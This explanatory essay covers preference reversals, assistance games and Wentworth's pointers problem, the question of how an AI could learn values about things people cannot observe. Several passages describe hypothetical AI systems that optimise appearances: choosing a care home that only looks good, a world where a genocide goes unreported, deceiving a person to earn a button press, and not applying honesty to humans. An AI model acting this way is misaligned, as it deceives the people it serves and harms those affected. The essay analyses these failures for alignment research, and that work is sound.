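In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of twelve pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. If choices and prices both reflect how much the students value the bets, the bet they chose should also get the higher price. But in the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic report in full, 127 of the students (73%) gave the long shot the higher price every time they had chosen the safe bet.

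Careless answers cannot explain this. Taking all the students and these six pairs together, the results were:

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Suppose the safe bet is the true favourite in a share p of cases, and that students sometimes slip at random when they choose and when they name prices. If a, b, c and d are the four shares in the table, from left to right and top to bottom, then

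p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side comes to about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no amount of random error could produce this table. Even if p were one half, the two kinds of contradiction would be equally common, and one was about fourteen times as common as the other.

Fourteen more students played for real money, answered each question three times and heard their earlier answers before giving their final ones. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safe bet all three times. He had priced it at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550. His answers implied that he would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for 400. He would then own neither bet and have lost 150 points, and the experimenter could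 repeat the trades. Of the eleven students they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this money pump. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

### Constructed or badly measured?

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. To price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose, they have no obvious starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible win affected only prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only choices. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes the view that emerged from two decades of such research, which is that people often construct a preference while they are answering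 instead of looking up one they already have.

On a less radical reading, the student always preferred the safe bet, and naming a price distorted his answer. We could test this by offering him a sure 475 points, which lies between his two prices. If he takes the points over the long shot, his price of 550 was too high and his choices may be consistent. But if he takes the long shot over the points, the points over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot, his choices form a cycle that no correction to his prices can remove.

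Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that preference reversals occur mainly because people overprice long shots, rather than because their choices are circular. This suggests that an observer could rely on choices and correct the prices. But *Diagnosing the causes of intertemporal preference reversals*, which studies choices between earlier and later payments, found many circular choices as well as inflated prices, even after allowing for imprecise answers. In that setting, choices do not give a consistent ranking either.

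How long a preference lasts after questioning could also help show whether people construct it when asked. Simon (2008) found that preferences that shifted during a decision returned to their earlier levels within a week, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. Simon takes this as evidence that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But it fits at least as well with the view that people already had preferences, since a preference can only return to its starting point if it had one. A planted preference that lasted would be stronger evidence for construction. Wu cites an experiment in which people who had accepted a swapped face carried the new preference into later choices. In Sweden, reversing people's answers to a political survey also shifted how they intended to vote, but Rieznik and colleagues found no such shift in Argentina.

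People may have a stable preference even when the value they report changes to fit the occasion. In *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022) consider a man who has paid $100 for a ticket to a basketball game that is worth $180 to him. On the day of the game there is a snowstorm, and he would pay $200 to avoid the drive. He should stay at home, but then he would have to admit that he wasted $100, so he tells himself that the game is worth $300, and goes. If the ticket had been free, he would have stayed at home without regret. If an observer asked him on the way to the game what it was worth, he would give the inflated value, but the observer could detect the inflation by comparing his behaviour with and without the earlier payment. Eyster and colleagues prove that, if their model is right, both a person's underlying utility and the excuses they are willing to adopt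 can be inferred from their choices in enough situations.

### When there is no definite value to find

The evidence so far seems to support a mix of both readings. Overpricing explains much of what happens with bets, but people's choices are not always consistent enough to be the standard for correcting everything else.

If people do construct some preferences, the observer faces a different problem from unidentifiability. Ben wants either tuna or anchovies, even if his purchases can't show which. But if the student forms his preference only when somebody asks, there may be no fact about which bet he preferred the day before. A statistical model will still produce a number for each bet, but which bet comes out ahead will depend on how the questionnaire was designed. The safe bet will if most of the questions asked for choices, and the long shot will if most asked for prices.

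Most values are probably not like this. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the average results of the bets, and nobody would expect a reversal if the safe bet paid $400. An observer could therefore record a range for each value instead of a single number, and leave comparisons within the range open. But people may not be able to say where their own ranges lie. The students who contradicted themselves rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, the same as the students who were consistent.

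### When the person knows that the machine is learning

People can communicate their values through actions as well as answers. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's values, but only the person knows what those values are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Because the person knows the machine is watching, they may choose an action to teach it what they value.

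Stuart Russell illustrates this with a woman called Harriet, who values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. Her robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. Harriet first chooses whether to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then chooses whether to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

| Harriet makes | The robot then makes | Total value to Harriet |
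|---|---|---|
| Two staples ($1.10) | 90 staples ($49.50) | $50.60 |
| One of each ($1.00) | 50 of each ($50.00) | $51.00 |

If she were working alone, she would make two staples. Because the robot will learn from her choice, she gives up 10 cents to show it that her preference is weak. The robot can work out that anyone who values paperclips at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents would do the same. If she chose perfectly but ignored the robot, her choice would reveal only which item she preferred, so the game removes some of the ambiguity about how much she prefers it.

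This works only if Harriet and the robot understand the situation the same way. If Harriet did not know the robot was learning, she would make two staples, and the robot would wrongly infer that she values paperclips at less than 44.6 cents. In 2019 Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved that if a machine is unsure whether people are trying to teach it, taking their behaviour literally is the more robust assumption. Harriet must also know her own values, so the game does not help with preferences she has not yet formed.

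### How long people take

Response times are another clue to the strength of a preference. In the standard account, called the *drift-diffusion model*, a diner's evidence for soup over salad builds up at an average rate v, with some random noise, until it reaches a threshold a on one side or the other. A stronger preference means a higher v, and a more cautious diner has a higher a. If P is the probability of choosing the preferred dish, then

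P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time to decide = (a/v) × (2P − 1)

The choices fix only the product of a and v, just as they fixed only the product of b and the utility gap. The times depend on a divided by v, so the two measurements together fix both numbers. Two diners might each order their favourite 73% of the time, so that av is about 0.5 for both. The one with a v of 0.5 and an a of 1 takes about 0.9 seconds to decide on average, while the one with a v of 0.25 and an a of 2 takes about 3.7 seconds. Someone who wants to please the diner who cares more therefore has a reason to pick the faster one.

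The comparison assumes that both diners' thoughts are equally noisy and that the observer has subtracted the time they spend reading the menu. It also doesn't distinguish a want from a mistake, since Lena may accept a cigarette instantly and regret it. Response times are more useful for finding choices between options that a person values almost equally. *Preference Reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2015) found that people took significantly longer over choices that their prices later contradicted. The paper attributes the reversals to imprecise evaluations combined with overpricing, which favours the view that people have a preference and measure it badly.

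### Choosing the questions

A machine can also choose its questions. A common method picks the question with the highest *information gain*, the one whose answer should reduce the machine's uncertainty the most. Suppose a robot gives even odds that a man minds having hot coffee carried close to him. Asking him to choose between a near route and a far one could resolve this uncertainty, but asking him to choose between two routes equally far from him would not reduce it, however unpredictable his answer.

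Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply this method to people who have already shown a robot how to do a task but could not attend to everything at once. In one example, a man demonstrates how to carry a mug. He keeps it well away from his laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to himself. An ordinary learner would conclude that he doesn't care about his own distance from the mug. The new method looks for features that he handled inconsistently across demonstrations and treats their importance as unknown. It keeps what it learned about the laptop and uses a language model to set aside features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The questions with the highest information gain are then mostly about the features he neglected.

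In simulations, this method scored 13% higher than standard questioning after five questions, averaged over 20 set-ups, and up to 30.8% higher in one of them. Merker and colleagues also tested it with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each task. The method's explanations name the feature the robot is unsure about, and people are asked to focus on it. Every participant answered questions both with and without these explanations. The corrected starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the inferred reward, and they worked best together. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to work out.

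People's explanations show whether they don't care about something or just aren't attending to it. The drawback is that a man who thinks only about his distance from the mug doesn't say how to weigh that against the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, the results with explanations improved at first and then got worse. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the feature over the others.

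The instruction to focus on one feature might also create the preference it is meant to uncover. Lichtenstein and Slovic changed which features of a bet mattered to people just by changing the question. Merker and colleagues could not have detected such an effect on their 12 participants' own values, because they had told the participants what to want.

In 2023 Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a language model write its own questions and interview people about their preferences. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote unprompted. Users said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. Their comments don't show whether the interview brought out something they already cared about, which would be useful, or helped to form their opinions.

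A model can also put its guesses about a person's values into words and let the person correct them. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of that person's values. On their four large data sets, the descriptions kept over 70% of the information in those ratings that helped predict the person's other ratings. The person can read and dispute a description, unlike a list of numbers. But most of the people whom Hall and colleagues met in the park accepted the opposite of an opinion they had just given, so a person's agreement with a profile is weak evidence that it is right. Developers could measure how weak by altering some of the profiles and counting how many people object.

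## What if the things a person values exist only in their picture of the world?

A language model's description of Nora's values includes wanting her mother to be happy, and Nora agrees. The description is correct, but neither Nora nor the model can observe her mother's happiness. Nora sees her mother's face and hears her voice, and infers from these whether her mother is happy.

As Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem*, most values are like this. An observer has to infer Nora's utility function, and the inputs to that function are themselves hidden variables in her world-model.

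### An agent that cares about what it cannot see

Wentworth replaces the person with an ideal reasoner, so that none of the difficulty comes from bias or confusion. The reasoner has a causal model, which lists the variables in the world and which of them affect which. Nora's model includes whether she visits on Sunday, whether her mother is happy and whether her mother smiles. The visit affects the happiness, and the happiness affects the smile. Nora chooses the action a that maximises

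E[u(X) | do(a)]

where X stands for all the variables in her model, u(X) is how good they are by her values, and E is an average weighted by her probabilities. The expression do(a) means that she imagines making a happen and works out what it would cause.

Suppose Nora assigns a value of 10 to her mother's happiness and −2 to the drive to visit her. She thinks her mother has an 80% chance of being happy if she visits and a 50% chance if she doesn't. Visiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 and staying at home is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she goes.

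Nora never observes most of the variables in this calculation. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it, and Nora may never learn whether her mother was really happy on Sunday. The 6 is her estimate of how well things will go by her own values, and she may never find out the true figure.

Nora also doesn't need to think about everything she values. Suppose the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai is worth 3 to her, and the stranger has a probability p of being happy. This adds 3p to the value of both visiting and staying at home, so she can ignore it. Wentworth compares such a reasoner to a "lazy" computer program, which works out a quantity only when it needs to. Nora can therefore value the happiness of people she has never thought about, although her choices will never show it.

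### Looking good and being good

Now Nora's mother needs a care home, and Nora asks an AI system to choose one. Home A is plain and decent. The staff of Home B neglect the residents but make the home look good to visitors.

| | What Nora would think it was worth | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| **Home A** | 5 | 5 |
| **Home B** | 6 | −10 |

A system trained on Nora's ratings picks Home B, which leaves her 15 worse off than Home A would have. Asking her to rate the homes again would not help, because she would give the same answers. Raters who couldn't see an agent's hidden error messages made the same kind of mistake, but somebody could have shown them the full record. In Wentworth's main example, nobody could take in the full record.

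In one example, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that few people hear about. The pictures don't show it, so she ranks this world equal to one without a genocide. She ranks worlds low when their pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system may conclude that she objects to news reports of mass graves, and choose a world where the killing goes unreported.

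The system could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them. But she would miss some of their consequences and get others wrong. Some actions might not fit into her world-model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

Some commenters on the essay doubted that people care about anything beyond appearances. One suggested that we want our friends to be happy, not just seem happy, because a false impression would eventually break down and upset us. Wentworth later described a case where the false impression would never break down. Suppose we pay someone to engrave our names on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. We would want the names to be there, even though we might never find out if somebody had left them off.

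A sceptic can answer that we are paying for a pleasant belief, and our choices cannot settle the matter. Let o be everything Nora will ever see, hear and do, and define a new utility function

v(o) = E[u(X) | o]

Let v be how good Nora would expect the world to be, given everything she had observed. The average of v over everything she might observe equals the average of u, so someone who cared only about v would make the same choices as Nora. This person would even refuse an offer to fool her, because the offer would be among the things she had observed.

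The two functions have different implications for somebody acting on Nora's behalf. If nothing ever makes her suspicious, Home B's value is 6 under v, but its true value under u is −10. We could ask Nora which function is right, and she would presumably say that she cares about her mother, not her own impressions. As with Lena, an observer would have to assume that she means what she says.

### Ghosts

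The care home example makes the problem look simpler than it is, because there is a fact about how the staff treat Nora's mother. Suppose Nora also wants her grandfather's ghost to be happy, so she lights incense for it. If there are no ghosts, what is the incense really worth to her?

Two beliefs about values conflict. The first is that people want things to be good, not merely to look good, which suggests that their values depend on the actual state of the world. The second is that people's values are about high-level things such as mothers and ghosts. They can't be about the complete physical state of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. But these high-level things are part of a person's picture of the world, and some of them may match nothing outside it. Wentworth therefore calls it a "type error" (a programming term for giving an operation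 the wrong kind of input) to ask whether his values are "actually" satisfied, as if they made sense outside his world-model.

The *pointers problem* is the problem of finding what, if anything, the variables in a person's world-model correspond to, either in the world or in somebody else's model, and of saying what "correspond" means. Until we can do that, it is unclear what it would mean for a system to have learned Nora's values.

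Wentworth thinks this is worse than the problem Steinhardt described, in which an observer has a misspecified model of a person. An observer who studies drink sales and leaves out temperature can add it later. But if the person's own model of the world is wrong, improving the observer's model won't fix it, and designers can't choose what people believe.

An eighteenth-century patient with an infection might want his four humours to be in balance. An assistant that adopted his model would bleed him, while one that used modern medicine would find nothing in his body that matched the humours. Most people would tell the second assistant to treat the infection, because he presumably wanted balanced humours for his health. This works only because his wish was a means to something that does exist, whereas Nora may want the ghost to be happy for its own sake.

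### Who decides how a concept carries over?

Several commenters thought ghosts posed no real problem, because if ghosts don't exist, nobody needs to worry about their happiness. They thought the worst an assistant could do was waste some incense, as Nora already does.

Abram Demski, whose earlier essays gave the problem its name, made the example harder in a 2021 follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*. Suppose Nora and almost everyone she knows explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If Nora learned that ghosts don't exist, she might keep her values and drop the explanation. She might drop every value she had explained in terms of ghosts, leaving only things like beauty and physical pleasure. Or she might try to work out which of the values she had explained this way she would have come to hold anyway. An assistant might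 correctly predict which of these she would do, but if Nora doesn't trust her own first reaction, she needs help thinking the question through, which a prediction doesn't provide.

A commenter on Demski's essay replied that few of a person's values depend on any one belief of this kind, so someone who stopped believing in ghosts would still protect her family. This seems right about ghosts, but it is less reassuring about Demski's other example, depression.

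People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes a range of symptoms. Many psychologists think the symptoms cause one another instead. For example, bad sleep leads to tiredness, which leads to low mood. Suppose Nora wants her brother's depression cured, and an AI system models all the links between his symptoms but has no variable for depression. The system should not aim to convince her that he is cured. It also should not fall back on her cruder model, because it would then help him less.

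Wentworth would look for the best translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that Nora has no obvious reason to want the closest one. He starts instead from what she would trust. She could come to believe that the system judges depression better than she does, just as she might believe that a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression does. She would also have to believe that the system's estimates follow her brother's actual condition, because a system that only aimed to match her own estimates could succeed by fooling her.

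In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Demski argued more generally that nobody should impose a rule for carrying concepts over from one model to another, because people have preferences about that too. Suppose an AI system believes that the moon is made of blue cheese. Nora would not want it to act on that belief, even if it knew her values perfectly. If she trusts the way the system forms its beliefs, a system that reasoned from her own beliefs would trust it too, so using her beliefs as well as her values loses nothing. Demski means the beliefs she would endorse on reflection, not every mistake she makes.

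Wentworth agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle concepts that match nothing. He still expected a general method to work for most concepts, and to report a failure for the rest instead of giving a wrong answer. Demski seems right that Nora should make the final decision. But a system that defers to her has to learn how she wants her concepts to carry over, and it can learn this only from her choices and her answers.

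A reviewer of Wentworth's essay suggested a formal way for values to survive a change of world-model. Nora has a simple core picture of the world, with states such as "mother happy" and "mother unhappy", and a reward r for each of them. Every more detailed theory that she might come to believe includes a map ι from its own states to the states of the core picture. The value of a detailed state s is then

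r(ι(s))

If Nora learns neuroscience, the map specifies which brain states count as happiness, so she can discover that her old picture was crude and still know what she wants. The weakness is that the core picture never changes. If it contains ghosts, every theory she considers has to include an account of their condition.

### Why useful concepts might be shared

Concepts like ghosts and humours, which refer to nothing real, may be unusual. Wentworth himself points out that an alien with a very different world-model could still notice trees, because examining one tree helps predict what the next is like. If the concepts in people's values mostly match real patterns like this, other minds may have the same concepts, and the pointers problem would be much smaller in practice.

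Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one reasoner's concept is guaranteed to carry over to another. They assume that the two reasoners make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that each has some hidden variable that fully explains why the two parts are related. The first reasoner's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Anyone who knows the variable learns nothing more about one part of the world by looking at the other.
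- Either part alone is enough to work the variable out.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. We can determine it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, studying the molecules in one portion gives us almost no further information about those in a distant one.

An example without a natural latent shows why the second condition matters. Nora's brother and aunt each visit Nora's mother and report whether she is happy. Nora thinks that her mother is happy half the time and that each report is independently right 90% of the time. The reports should then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An assistant with no concept of happiness could use a different model, in which the brother gives each answer half the time and the aunt repeats his answer 82% of the time. This model gives every combination of reports the same probability as Nora's does, but nothing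 in it corresponds to Nora's mother being happy on a day when the brother is wrong.

Suppose instead that her mother's mood shows in a hundred independent signs, such as how she eats and sleeps, each right 90% of the time. If we divide the signs into two batches of fifty, the majority in either batch is almost certain to be right. Happiness now comes very close to meeting both conditions. Any variable that explains why the two batches agree must contain the information they share, which includes almost all the information about whether her mother is happy. An assistant with a very different model would still have something that Nora could translate as "happy".

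Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives this guarantee. The other reasoner could always use the whole first batch of signs as its hidden variable, or the whole second batch, so a concept is sure to carry over only if either batch alone reveals it. The conditions only need to hold approximately. For example, if someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, the second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first. On average, about 0.06 bits of uncertainty remain, compared with 1 bit for a single fair flip.

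The theorem helps with the case of the missing friend. People learned what a good life is from friends they could see, so the concept can still apply to the missing friend even if nobody ever finds out how that friend is doing.

It helps the residents of Home B less. If the staff control every sign that Nora and the assistant consider, the two batches share only how happy her mother seems, so the theorem guarantees a common concept of that. For it to guarantee a common concept of her real condition, the batches would have to include signs that the staff can't fake, perhaps recordings from hours when nobody is visiting, and Nora and the assistant would have to agree on what those signs were likely to show.

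### How far the reply goes

*Condensation* (2025), also by Demski, describes a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks and label each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label. The clerks want to fetch as little text as possible, so they put whatever two subjects share, such as the equations used in both fluid mechanics and population biology, into a separate notebook. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same answers have closely corresponding notebooks.

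Demski notes that a nearly perfect arrangement does not always exist, and that the theory leaves out how much thinking the clerks have to do. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) explains that both theories also assume the two minds already share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derive other shared concepts from those. In a 2024 discussion of an earlier essay also called *Natural Latents*, a defender of the approach accepted that choosing which features to compare is a separate question, but expected most choices to lead to the same groupings.

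There is practical evidence for shared concepts too. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might mean. Researchers have also found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar ones.

One commenter on the 2020 essay concluded that a capable AI system would learn what people mean from ordinary English, and today's language models largely do. Wentworth answered that developers also have to direct the system at the right concept. Suppose they train a system to get a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion power station design. The system may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with dangerous side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button.

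The evidence is also thinnest for the concepts that matter most to people. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) notes that work on natural latents relies on examples such as gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely discusses friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes testing the theory on a list that includes monogamy and consciousness. A reader doubted that even "chair" would pass. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, and a mind with no interest in sitting might never group them.

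Another reader raised the example of honesty. An ant trap makes ants carry home poison as if it were food, but we wouldn't normally call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as creatures we communicate with. If honesty applies only between minds of roughly similar ability, a far more capable AI system might not apply it to us, even if the system understood the human concept perfectly well.

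In *What Is the Alignment Problem* (2025), Wentworth considers what to do when a goal depends on a pattern that does not hold. Suppose a farmer wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. This goal makes sense only because hens usually form a pecking order. If the hens pecked one another in a circle, no hen could be third. The farmer could try to make the hens form an order, or he could ask why he wanted the hen to be third and pursue that aim another way.

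Wentworth thinks patterns fail less often than people fear. A pattern can still hold despite a few exceptions or a more detailed theory, just as temperature remained a valid concept after the discovery of molecules. By the same reasoning, depression could remain a good concept even if its symptoms cause one another, as long as they usually occur together.

Wentworth applies the same test to the idea of human values. On his account, the brain receives a stream of reward signals and tries to explain them by assigning values to things in its world-model. If rewards tend to arrive around sports cars, and nothing else the brain already values accounts for them, it assigns a high value to sports cars. Nora's values would then be hidden variables in her own model, and she could be unsure of them or change her mind about them as new evidence came in. Wentworth thinks this account is roughly right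 but says it still needs testing. If brains do not work even approximately like this, he thinks it probably makes no sense to talk about human values as he means them.
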